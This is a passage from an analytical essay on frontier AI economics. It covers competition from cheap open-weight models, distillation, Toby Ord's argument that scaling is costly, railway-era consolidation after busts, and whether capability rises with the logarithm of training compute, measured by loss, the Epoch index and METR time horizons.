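This only works if the leader's advantage lasts long enough to repay the cost. In Amodei's stylised accounts, a $1 billion model brings in $3 billion a year after running costs, so it breaks even after four months of full sales. The technology analyst Evans (2026) observed in July that the top labs had been overtaking each other every month or two since the beginning of 2025. The blogger benn, in *This is why we can't have nice things*, compared a leading model to a big-budget film that makes a fortune for about a month. A model keeps selling after another overtakes it, so a short lead may still be long enough. But these observations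 suggest that competition might be too strong for Aghion and Howitt's argument to hold, a possibility that Goldstein and Salib hardly consider.

### Whether buyers accept "nearly as good"

Several Chinese releases in the summer of 2026 tested this argument. On 16 July the start-up Moonshot released Kimi K3. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reported that, in Moonshot's own tests, K3 generally scored above OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 but below Anthropic's newer Claude Fable 5.

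Vox then argued that such models could turn frontier AI into a low-margin business, in an article that ChinaTechNews republished as *AI could end up too cheap to control* (2026). Investors valued OpenAI and Anthropic at nearly $1 trillion each, partly because they expected the enormous cost of building a leading model to keep competitors out. Facebook had never needed such protection, because adding a user cost it almost nothing and, unlike an AI lab, it did not have to keep replacing its product. If three Chinese companies could nearly match the best American models within two months, at much lower prices, then training costs burdened the leaders but did little to keep competitors out. Goldstein and Salib's conclusion is the same, though the article considers it from the shareholders' point of view.

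In tests by the research firm Artificial Analysis, the average task cost $0.04 with DeepSeek's best model, $0.95 with K3 and $2.75 with Fable, according to The Economist's *AI labs in the US are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals*. On the marketplace OpenRouter, American and Chinese models were used about equally in May. In June, use of American models rose by two thirds while use of Chinese models tripled, and by mid-July Chinese open-weight models held the top five places, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026).

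A model's share of use can differ greatly from its share of revenue, because prices vary so much. An investor told Axios that open-source models would eventually handle 95 per cent of companies' queries and leave 5 per cent for OpenAI or Anthropic. If DeepSeek handled 95 per cent of tasks and Fable handled the other 5 per cent, Fable would still bring in 78 per cent of the revenue at The Economist's prices. If K3 replaced DeepSeek, Fable's share would be 13 per cent.

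Spending data from the payments company Ramp, which covers 70,000 American firms, is more useful. Landymore reported in August that Fable 5's share of spending on Anthropic's tools had levelled off at 11 per cent because companies kept it for their hardest problems. Many buyers therefore accept models that are "nearly as good". But some of the cheaper models they chose were older ones from Anthropic, so that money stayed with the leader.

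AI model prices have fallen. Ars Technica's *OpenAI and Anthropic in price war as Chinese AI rivals gain ground* (2026) reported that OpenAI had cut the price of its small model GPT-5.6 Luna by 80 per cent, and that Anthropic was selling a new model, Claude Opus 5, at half the price of Fable 5. Even after OpenAI's cut, DeepSeek's V4 Flash cost 60 per cent less per task than Luna and scored only one point lower on Artificial Analysis's index, according to Fortune's *Has the AI race shifted from U.S. vs. China* (2026). Some of the pressure came from outside China. Big Technology's *AI Model Prices Are Falling At The Worst Moment* reported that Meta, SpaceX and Moonshot had all released new low-priced models within eight days.

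Thompson thought the alarm was overblown. He argued that even if intelligence becomes a commodity, each seller's profit will depend on its costs. He gave the example of three suppliers that can each make 10 units, at $10, $15 and $20 a unit, when buyers want 25 units at $20. All three sell at $20. The cheapest makes $100, the next makes $50, and the last makes nothing and cannot pay its fixed costs. Thompson believes that Anthropic and OpenAI are probably among the cheapest producers of a given level of intelligence, because they serve the most customers and use their best models to improve their own efficiency. He thought their prices were high because compute was scarce and they could not meet demand.

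K3's pricing partly supports Thompson's argument. Moonshot charged $15 per million output tokens, against $30 for OpenAI's leading model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but K3 reportedly used many more tokens to reach an answer. DeepSeek's smaller model, V4 Flash, fits his argument less well. The Economist found an outside company selling access to it for $0.18 per million tokens, while DeepSeek itself charged $0.28. A company that did not build the model has little reason to sell it at a loss, so V4 Flash is probably cheap to run. Thompson may be right about the hardest work but wrong about routine work, where the steel mills also started.

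### What a follower has to pay for

The $5 million figure for DeepSeek V3 covers training the finished model but not the research that made such cheap training possible. Goldstein and Salib answer that OpenAI's published figure also leaves out research, and that anyone can now build a model like V3 for about $5 million because DeepSeek has done the research. Their reply is fair as a comparison between V3 and GPT-4, but a company that repeats DeepSeek's method gets a late-2024 model. To be close behind the frontier in 2026, it needs to do its own research or get the results from someone else.

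Followers also need more and more hardware. Caixin's opinion column *从DeepSeek到Kimi K3* (2026) described large models as a heavy industry of chips, power grids and capital, and called the falling cost of AI in China largely an illusion once a real technical advance is at stake. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. After the launch, Moonshot ran so short of compute that it stopped taking new subscriptions. Semafor's *Kimi K3 threatens AI business models* (2026) noted that running the full model takes a cluster of Nvidia chips worth several million dollars.

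Open weights do spread that expense. Moonshot pays to train K3, and any cloud company that already owns suitable chips can sell access to it. Competition among those hosts lowers prices further, as it did with V4 Flash, and customers do not depend on Moonshot for supply. The competition also leaves Moonshot with less revenue to pay for K3's successor.

### What followers take from the leaders

In 2017 Google seemed certain to dominate AI. It had just invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and it had plenty of money and data centres. Goldstein and Salib point out that OpenAI and Anthropic overtook Google anyway, which they take as evidence that newcomers can win. The example also shows how much newcomers can gain from published research, since Google had described the transformer in an open paper.

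Followers can now learn directly from the leaders' models through distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Morningstar's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* reported that Anthropic has accused Moonshot, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Alibaba of doing this on an industrial scale through thousands of unauthorised accounts. Thompson thinks distillation explains only part of the Chinese labs' success, but he still calls it a big advantage because a lab can use a leader's model as a teacher instead of building reinforcement-learning environments from scratch.

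If he is right, OpenAI and Anthropic pay part of the cost of a cheap model. Goldstein and Salib expect fast following to continue indefinitely because of the scaling curve and better methods. Neither depends on distillation, but judging by the table of costs, both work more slowly without it. Followers would also slow down if a leader went bankrupt or kept its best model for internal use.

Governments can also cut off the supply of cheap models. Wright (2026) reports in *China Built Cheap AI. Now It's Building a Great Wall Around It* that in July 2026 Chinese officials were talking with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the country's best models, including open ones. Later that month President Xi Jinping called for openness in AI, and Alibaba, which had stopped releasing the weights of its leading models, said it would release those of its newest one. If China did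 restrict access, American open-weight developers could not easily replace its models. The leading American labs forbid distillation in their terms of service, and Thompson notes that Thinking Machines, an American company that had just released an open-weight model, relied on Chinese models to start its reinforcement learning.

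## The case that the returns are too small to pay

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, accepts the same curve as Altman and Amodei. Altman says that more money keeps buying more intelligence, while Ord says that steady gains in intelligence require exponentially growing spending. These claims are mathematically the same, since K = a ln S rearranges to S = e^(K/a). But in *The Scaling Paradox*, Ord concludes that progress per dollar is probably getting worse on most measures, even while the models improve quickly. If revenue fails to keep up with spending, companies that depend on AI alone will run out of money, and richer companies can buy their assets.

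### A brute-force method

One of Ord's examples is a chart that OpenAI published with o1, a 2024 model that reasons at length before it answers. The chart shows o1's accuracy on hard school mathematics problems rising in a straight line with compute, but each step along the horizontal axis multiplies the compute, so the returns diminish steeply.

When the resources needed to solve a problem grow exponentially, computer scientists usually conclude that the problem is intractable, at least with the method in use. Ord compares scaling to brute force, which means trying every possible answer. Someone who tries every combination on a four-digit padlock may need 10,000 attempts, and a fifth digit raises that to 100,000. One more digit takes ten times the effort, much as 10 more points in the worked example take ten times the money.

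Ord makes the same point about the GPT models, each of which used about 70 times as much compute as the one before. He writes that in most fields, people would take needing so much more compute as proof that a method was scaling badly. If GPT-4 cost $63 million, the figure tmychow gives, and the price of compute stayed the same, another 70-fold increase would cost about $4.4 billion and the next about $309 billion. Cheaper chips and better methods would reduce both costs.

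The research that first persuaded the labs to build bigger models found a power law. Ord considers this better than an exponential cost curve, though the returns are still extremely poor. In 2020 OpenAI measured how a model's test loss, roughly how badly it predicts text it has not seen, falls as training compute rises. The loss was proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05, so halving it takes 20 doublings of compute, or about a million times as much.

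The padlock comparison has a weakness, because trying combinations achieves nothing until the lock opens, whereas each generation of models is useful in itself. Brute force is a good method if the answers are valuable enough and the budget is large enough, and Ord agrees. He thinks scaling impressed Amodei and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, because a large company could afford runs thousands of times bigger than any before, and because the result might be a technology able to replace more than half of all human labour. Ord is confident about the cost, but his doubts about profit depend on what buyers will pay.

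Ord later extended the argument to RL and inference, which he also considers inefficient. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, February 2026), he thought that adding compute to pre-training was already yielding less and that RL and inference would soon follow. He expected the boost that scaling has given AI since 2020 to become about half as important. He forecast only a slight slowdown in 2026, because developers still had room to increase RL compute by a factor of about 100, and an appreciable one from 2027. He did not rule out a new way of using compute that would restart the trend. *METR Time Horizons*, a LessWrong post, similarly forecasts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once RL takes up a sizeable share of compute.

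### Whether value rises as fast as cost

Ben West, a commenter in the thread, asked Ord about two OpenAI graphs showing that its compute and revenue had each roughly tripled every year. OpenAI described a cycle in which compute produces better models, which bring in revenue that pays for more compute. West took this to mean that exponentially rising costs are no problem if value rises exponentially too.

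Ord accepted the numbers but doubted the explanation. If tripling compute triples revenue, then revenue is proportional to compute, whereas accuracy rises only as compute to the power 0.05. Both can be true if revenue grows as the twentieth power of accuracy, but Ord found it hard to believe that such a messy relationship would make revenue almost exactly proportional to compute, and keep it so while the labs changed their training methods. He thought it more likely that revenue determined how much compute OpenAI could afford. He also doubted that ten times the compute in one of those years would have brought in ten times the revenue. This is a good objection to the graphs, but it doesn't show that value lags behind cost.

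West's other evidence came from METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. West thought it was too simple to argue that a doubled time horizon cannot justify more than a doubling of compute costs. That argument assumes that an hour of human work always costs the same, so a task that takes twice as long is worth exactly twice as much.

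On recent figures, though, even the simple version favours the AI companies. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons double about every 3.6 months, or grow about tenfold a year. Epoch AI, Ord's source for compute, put the growth in compute for the largest training runs at fourfold a year. If both trends hold, the value of the longest tasks models can complete will grow faster than training budgets.

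This comparison leaves out the cost of running the models, and METR tries to find the best performance a model can reach at any price. Ord warned that such a test might barely reflect a very large rise in costs. In a December 2025 essay, he found tentative evidence that AI agents were becoming more expensive per hour of human work they replaced. A later analysis of METR's data put the cost of successful work near each model's time horizon at roughly 3 per cent of the human cost, with no upward trend. It also found that Ord had divided the budget needed for the longest tasks by the length of a much shorter task, which made the agents look more expensive than they were.

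Revenue is more direct evidence. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose about sevenfold, from $9–10 billion at the end of 2025 to $65 billion by July 2026. Amodei estimated that the industry's compute was growing threefold a year. At least one company's revenue was therefore growing faster than the industry's compute, although its revenue growth slowed in the third quarter.

*After the AI Crash* (2026), a policy paper from Vanderbilt University, says that companies are investing trillions of dollars based on tens of billions in revenue, and cites a J.P. Morgan forecast of $5 trillion of investment in AI infrastructure. Recovering $5 trillion over ten years would take $500 billion a year before any running costs, nearly eight times Anthropic's annualized revenue in July. Revenue has grown a great deal since the paper came out in March, but it would have to keep growing for several more years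 to reach that level.

### The results of 2026

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He had found it with the company's model Claude. The community behind Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof, certified it the next day. The proof showed that steep costs had not stopped models from improving. Ord had not predicted that they would, since he expected most of the slowdown to come later.

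Whether such results also weaken his claim about cost depends on their price and what they are worth. In *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series*, a LessWrong user suggested that a logarithmic curve may matter less if there are thresholds, so that one $100,000 query can solve an open research problem when a $100 query cannot. The mathematical results of 2026 make this more plausible. But the proof that Altman mentioned cost about $10 million, while the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a solution to the Riemann hypothesis. Since prize money will not cover this kind of work, it has to pay for itself through better products, new customers, or methods that make the next model cheaper.

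The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes an experiment that measured cost directly. METR gave AI agents a task on which volunteers had been competing, training a small language model as fast as possible. By METR's rough estimate, people needed about $2,500 of labour for each 1 per cent improvement in speed, so $10,000 would have bought about 4 per cent. Six models could each spend up to $10,000 per run, and the best two, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, achieved gains of about 1 and 1.5 per cent. Agents were cheaper than people only for budgets up to somewhere between $0 and $3,300, depending on the model. Ord would expect this pattern of cheap early gains and poor returns on extra spending. However, METR did not test the stronger models released since, and it measured agents working without people.

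Benchmarks may also overstate how much useful work the models can do. Ord noted that RL improves only the abilities that developers can check automatically and care enough to train. METR's November tests support his point. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that AI models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared benchmark-based estimates of the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time with companies' measurements from their own work. The estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Customers pay for ordinary work, so this gap matters more to revenue than a benchmark record.

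The strongest evidence against Ord comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR saw no strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Evidently, the slight slowdown Ord describes had not reached Anthropic by October.

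A faster pace could weaken the claim about cost as well. Effective compute had been growing 12-fold a year, so adding points on the worked example's scale twice as fast requires 144-fold growth. If hardware still grew fourfold, methods would have to improve by a factor of 36. A 10-point step costs ten times as much as the previous one at any given moment, but a firm that waited a year would pay less than a third of what the previous step had cost. At the low end of METR's range, methods would improve by a factor of about 6, and the next step would still cost about 60 per cent more than the previous one. Anthropic may simply have increased its own compute faster, in which case it paid for the extra speed. Outsiders cannot settle this from METR's report, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

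Ord allowed that models good enough to improve themselves might escape the curve for a while. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect something like that in 2027, the year for which Ord forecast a slowdown. They think that at some point that year a company would probably rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI.

### Railways after the crash

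Even if Ord's doubts about profit prove right, the market may end up with only a few firms. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, argues in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (November 2026) that a railway-style bust in AI could let the dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first.

American railway history supports much of the comparison. Companies laid about 71,000 miles of track in the 1880s, according to the encyclopedia article *The Railroads*, and raced to claim the best sites until some regions had more track than they needed. After a financial panic in 1893, nearly 200 railways with 41,000 miles of track went into receivership, in which a court appoints someone to run an insolvent company. Lubben's *Railroad Receiverships and Modern Bankruptcy Theory* finds that about half of the largest American railways of the period went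 through a receivership between 1890 and 1917. By 1906 seven groups controlled about two thirds of the country's 228,000 miles of track.

James J. Hill's career fits Wheeler's warning. His Great Northern was one of the few big western railways to survive the panic, and he later controlled its bankrupt rival, the Northern Pacific. But elsewhere bankers did much of the buying. J.P. Morgan's syndicate assembled the Southern Railway out of bankrupt lines, as Kshirsagar recounts in *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*. The railways also kept combining after business had recovered. The bust had made lines cheap, and the recovery helped to pay for combining them, as the railways' income after operating expenses rose by more than 70 per cent between 1899 and 1906.

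Kshirsagar, who directs a technology policy clinic at Princeton, found that ownership also became more concentrated after two later busts. Samuel Insull's electricity empire collapsed in 1932, and regional monopolies followed. After the telecommunications crash of the early 2000s, Verizon bought the former WorldCom, and Level 3 bought the assets of several bankrupt competitors. But in all three cases the public kept benefiting from the investment, because the track, power stations and fibre-optic cable lasted for decades.

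He expects AI to leave less behind because he estimates that its chips stay useful for one to three years. If a crash came in 2027, a newcomer who bought a bankrupt company's two-year-old chips would compete against firms with current ones. He thinks only Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta have enough steady cash to keep replacing their hardware. AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* likewise argues that the big technology companies have enough money to bear short-term losses and collect the long-term gains.

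Old chips might be more useful than Kshirsagar expects if the crash came from a slowdown like the one Ord forecasts. If the newest models were only slightly better, a newcomer could run a good existing model on cheap second-hand hardware instead of buying the newest chips. Open-weight models do not wear out, and anyone who has the files can keep using them after the developer fails. Kshirsagar considers these models the main hope for spreading the benefits of AI. *After the AI Crash* proposes that Congress turn abandoned data centres into a public cloud, which would keep some capacity away from the largest firms.

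An AI bust would hurt the likely buyers too. If Anthropic failed, the cloud companies would lose one of their biggest customers. But Anthropic's spending commitments would make them major creditors, and they might be well placed to take over its technology and staff, much as Microsoft, Amazon and Google did with three start-ups in 2024.

In Amodei's scenario, three or four companies survive because their models earn good margins. After a bust, the survivors would instead be companies that could pay for AI with income from search, advertising or software, and they might absorb Anthropic and OpenAI. Cheap imitation could even help cause the bust, if followers took the leaders' profits before the leaders had recovered their training costs.

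Ord's forecast also gives a reason to expect less consolidation. He thinks compute will no longer be the main factor in which lab is ahead, and good researchers will matter more. A smaller lab with better ideas could then compete with the largest labs, if it could still raise money after the crash.

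## Whether capability rises with the logarithm of training compute

Altman, Amodei and Ord all accept that returns are logarithmic, though they draw different conclusions from this. The measurements partly support them, since models improve steadily as their training compute multiplies. But whether the curve is logarithmic depends on the scale used to measure capability. On METR's time horizon, one of the most widely quoted scales, the curve is closer to a power law.

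### Prediction error

Pre-training gives the cleanest evidence, because a developer can measure how well a model predicts the next token without writing a test. The usual measure is the loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. A loss of 2.4 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 9 per cent.

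Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published the best-known measurements in 2020, and Ord's figure of a million times the compute to halve the loss comes from them. They found that loss fell in a nearly straight line against compute on a graph with logarithmic axes, which is the mark of a power law. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that developers were building models too large for the amount of text they trained them on. Their own model, Chinchilla, beat one with four times as many parameters that had used the same compute. Spending compute more sensibly lowered the curve, but the curve kept its general form:

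L = L₀ + B × F^(−α)

Here L is the loss, F is the training compute, and B and α are constants. L₀ is the part of the loss that no amount of compute can remove, because nobody can predict language perfectly. The rest is the reducible error.

With an exponent α of 0.05, ten times the compute leaves 10^(−0.05) of the reducible error, or 89.1 per cent. A logarithmic curve with the same starting point and slope, 1 − 0.05 ln F, where F is the factor by which compute grows, gives 88.5 per cent. The results are close because F^(−α) equals e^(−α ln F), and e^(−x) is very close to 1 − x when x is small. The curves differ substantially only after compute has grown a great deal.

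| Compute multiplied by | Reducible error left (power law) | Logarithmic approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.891 | 0.885 |
| 100 | 0.794 | 0.770 |
| 1,000 | 0.708 | 0.655 |
| 10,000 | 0.631 | 0.539 |
| 1 million | 0.501 | 0.309 |
| 1 billion | 0.355 | −0.036 |

Compute rose about 5,000-fold from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Over that range the power law leaves 65 per cent of the reducible error and the logarithm 57 per cent, a modest difference for four years of progress. The last row shows that the logarithm cannot hold forever, since error cannot fall below zero. The power law also predicts less improvement than the logarithm. Each tenfold increase in compute removes 11 per cent of the remaining error, so the gains get smaller.

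Altman's formula can still be made exact by defining capability as −ln(reducible error). Every tenfold increase in compute then adds the same 0.115 to capability.

The compute needed to reduce loss depends heavily on the exponent. InfiX AI, a developer of open models, measured the exponent again for *InfiX-V1* (2026) and found that loss followed 2.426 × F^(−0.0597), where F is compute in units of about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. At that exponent, halving the loss takes about 110,000 times the compute, compared with a million times at an exponent of 0.05. The fit has no term for irreducible loss. If half of a model's loss is irreducible, an exponent of 0.05 for the whole loss means an exponent of 0.1 for the half that compute can reduce.

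InfiX AI then trained shallow models and added layers partway through training. These grown models reached the same loss with about 20 per cent less compute. In the formula K = a ln(ES), that saving is a rise in efficiency, E. But InfiX AI fitted both sets of models with one shared exponent, so its results cannot show whether a better method also changes how steep the curve is.

### From error to test scores

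Customers care about what a model can do, and loss is a poor guide to that. Benchmark questions vary in difficulty, so scores start near zero for weak models, rise quickly as models improve enough to answer the easier questions, and level off when there is little left to gain. They therefore follow an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of compute.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, measured these curves using the scores of about 7,000 models on six benchmarks. Most public models have had further training to follow instructions or serve a special purpose, and one pre-trained model can have many such versions. So for each amount of pre-training compute, Zhang and colleagues estimated the score that only 2 per cent of models beat, which is close to the best that developers had achieved with that much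 compute.

At 10²⁴ FLOP, about a twentieth of GPT-4's compute, the estimated ceiling was 83 per cent on a test of following instructions, 56 per cent on a broad set of academic exam questions and 42 per cent on graduate-level science questions. A simple S-curve fitted the data about as well as a more flexible curve.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the curves lasted by fitting them to the models of one period and checking them against those of the next. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of newer models below the curve stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98 per cent. On hard mathematics problems, newer models kept scoring above the old curve, so the same amount of compute produced higher scores than before. Compute was also less informative than the results on the four benchmarks suggest, because a flat line fitted without it missed the 98 per cent target by 3.6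 points on average on newer models, against 2.2 for the S-curve.

Before further training, larger models often scored below smaller ones. Afterwards, the best scores rose consistently with compute. Pre-training compute therefore seems to limit how well a model can perform, and how close it comes to that limit depends on its developers' methods. On tests of knowledge, the pre-trained models were already near the limit, but in mathematics and instruction-following they were far below it.

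On a single benchmark, the same improvement can look like accelerating progress when models are near the bottom of the S-curve and like a plateau when they are near the top. A test of Altman's formula therefore needs a scale with no maximum score.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Epoch AI built such a scale by combining many benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method, which they developed at Epoch AI with co-authors and funding from Google DeepMind. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-curve:

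score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(K − D)))

K is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and s sets how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 per cent. If s is 1, a model scores 73 per cent when its capability is one unit above the difficulty and 88 per cent when it is two units above.

The data consisted of 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs. Two models that were never tested on the same benchmark can still be compared if other models were tested on both of their benchmarks. Ho and colleagues excluded models with results on three benchmarks or fewer, since these would have had little overlap with the others. They then adjusted every K, D and s together until the formula matched the actual scores as closely as possible.

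The equation does not fix the scale's zero or the size of its units, so Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of WinoGrande, a benchmark of common-sense language puzzles, to 0 and its s to 1. On this scale GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, GPT-4o 1.77 and GPT-5 2.65. The published index uses the same approach with different units, which give GPT-5 a score of 150.

Neither release dates nor compute went into the fit. Ho and colleagues could therefore ask how capability depends on compute without having assumed the answer. They used the formula

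K = a ln F + c

where a is the slope and c reflects the quality of the training methods. To hold the methods still, they compared models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama, because each generation used much the same data and techniques throughout. The slope was 0.18 for the first generation, 0.20 for Llama 2 and 0.12 for Llama 3.1.

Since ln 10 is about 2.3, ten times the compute adds between 0.28 and 0.46 units. The best models were gaining 0.55 units a year at the time, so a firm with ten times a rival's compute and the same methods would have been about six to ten months ahead. On a benchmark with WinoGrande's s of 1, ten times the compute at an average slope would raise a score from 50 to about 60 per cent, or from 90 to about 93 per cent.

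This is the most direct support for Altman's formula, but it rests on four models in each of three families, all from one company, and the slopes differ a lot between families. Ho and colleagues could not explain why Llama 3.1 had gained so little from compute. One possible reason is that Meta trained the small and large Llama 3.1 models on the same text, so the extra compute went into making the model larger without adding more training text. But Meta also did this with Llama 2, which has the steepest slope.

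The units of the index also come partly from the choice of S-curve. Gregory Lewis objects in *General capability* (2026) that this choice sets the distance between two models by stipulation. The formula treats a rise from 27 to 50 per cent as one unit of capability on every benchmark with the same s, and nothing outside the formula confirms that these steps are equal. Other S-curves fit benchmark data about as well, though Lewis concedes that switching to one would change the details more than the general picture. He also replaced each score with the model's rank, which keeps the order but discards the distances, and the graph looked much the same, with a correlation of about 0.97. Because ranks alone give nearly the same result, the data are weak evidence that the distances are right.

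### The same models on a different scale

METR's time horizon measures AI capability in units of time, which are easy to understand. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, runs each model on the same tasks several times, and fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the time the tasks took people. The horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50 per cent success rate.

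Ho and colleagues compared their index with the horizons of models that had both. They fitted a formula to about 60 per cent of those models and checked it on the rest:

H = exp(3.69K − 4.58)

H is the horizon in minutes. The formula fits well, with an R² of 0.85, which means it accounts for 85 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. For GPT-4 it gives 3.8 minutes, and the estimate from METR's own data is about 4.

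Substituting K = a ln F + c into this formula turns the logarithm into a power law, because the exponential undoes the logarithm:

H = constant × F^(3.69a)

| Model family | Slope a | Index units from ten times the compute | Exponent for the horizon | Horizon multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.66 | 4.6 |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.46 | 0.74 | 5.5 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.44 | 2.8 |

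Ho and colleagues use the natural logarithm, so a reader who took their slopes as gains per tenfold increase would mistakenly calculate exponents of only 0.19 to 0.32.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) tested the power law more directly in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They plotted time horizon against training compute, both on logarithmic axes, within two families of open-weight models, Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. A single slope for all 30 data points explained 91 per cent of the variation within the groups. The points levelled off somewhat at the top, perhaps because the larger models were trained on too little text for their size. When they replaced each model's compute with the smallest amount that could have produced the same loss, the variation explained rose to 95 per cent.

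Their exponent was about 0.45, so ten times the compute makes the horizon 2.8 times longer, which matches the table's result for Llama 3.1. This agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because Llama 3.1 is in both datasets. METR had also measured the Llama models less carefully than usual, and the Qwen horizons were estimated from benchmark scores. A curve whose exponent could shrink at larger scales fitted slightly better, so returns in horizon length may diminish faster than a pure power law predicts.

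*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) gives a reason to expect a power law, drawn from theoretical work by Sinha and colleagues. Suppose a long task consists of n independent steps and a model fails each one with probability ε. The model completes the task with probability (1 − ε)^n, which falls to one half when n is about 0.69/ε. A model that fails 1 per cent of steps can therefore complete a 69-step task half the time, and one that fails 0.5 per cent can complete a 138-step task half the time. Halving the error rate doubles this horizon, so if the error rate falls as a power of compute, the horizon rises as a power of compute.

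However, the exponents differ, at about 0.05 for the fall in loss and about 0.45 to 0.7 for the rise in horizon. If the explanation is right, a model's mistakes in real work must fall far faster than its errors in predicting text. That is plausible, because many prediction errors are choices between two equally good words. Real agents can also notice and fix mistakes, which the calculation leaves out.

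Altman's formula is therefore roughly right for the index and wrong for the horizon, although both measure the same models. Musk's rule that ten times the compute doubles capability implies an exponent of 0.30, which is still too low for the horizon.

Returns to compute still diminish on this scale. Even at the highest exponent in the table, ten times the compute gives a horizon only 5.5 times longer. If a company's revenue were proportional to the horizon, its costs would rise faster than its revenue. For extra compute alone to keep paying for itself, the value of a model would have to rise at least as fast as the horizon raised to a power between about 1.4 and 2.3. This requirement is much more specific than "super-exponential" value, and sales figures could in principle test it.

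Lewis thinks it is hopeless to choose between the two pictures, since neither measures capability itself. Claude Opus 4.5 had an estimated horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719. He points out that if the horizon measured capability, this one update would be a bigger advance than everything from the beginning of computing to Opus 4.5. He suspects that the horizon grows exponentially because the time a person needs rises steeply as a task gets harder.

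A reanalysis of METR's data supports part of his complaint. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) drops the assumption that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Using 228 tasks and 26 models, it finds that difficulty hardly rises as human time goes from 2 to 30 minutes, then rises almost steadily with the logarithm of time. A model that goes from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one has therefore improved much less than one that goes from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both horizons grew tenfold. Its method also predicted success on held-out tasks better than METR's did.

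This affects any exponent estimated from older models. GPT-4's horizon lies in the flat stretch, as would those of models of similar strength. Part of the apparent return to compute among these models may come from a run of tasks that were all about equally hard. A power law fitted to them might not hold for models that can work for a day.

### Why progress over time does not isolate compute

Growth is fastest in comparisons over time. Kinniment and colleagues, for example, found that horizons doubled every 3.6 months. The best public models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 some had reached 27 hours on METR's newer, harder tasks.

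The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than their lengths. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), by the LessWrong user ErnestScribbler, allowed for errors in METR's estimates of how long tasks take people, which come from only a few attempts per task and, for some tasks, from an expert's guess. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. But a consistent error in these estimates as large as the usual difference between two people would make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. The check also could not rule out that METR had timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, which might change the doubling time as well.

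If compute for the largest training runs grew fourfold a year, the exponents from the Llama families imply that this growth alone would have made horizons 1.8 to 2.8 times longer each year. Horizons actually grew about tenfold a year, so on a logarithmic scale larger training runs would account for between a quarter and a little under half of the growth. Most of the rest must have come from better methods or from compute spent in other ways.

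Within a family of models that share the same methods, ten times the compute gives a horizon about three times as long. The trend across OpenAI's models is steeper. Whitfill and colleagues found that the company's research compute and its models' horizons grew at nearly the same rate from 2018 to 2025, which would imply a horizon ten times as long for ten times the compute. But that trend combines the effect of more compute with the effect of changes in methods.

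Whitfill and colleagues nevertheless think compute drives the whole trend, because researchers need it for the experiments that lead to better methods. In their model, the pace of new ideas depends on the compute available for experiments, and halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon. They combined this with OpenAI's spending plans and forecast that models would reach a one-month horizon in 2033 instead of 2029.

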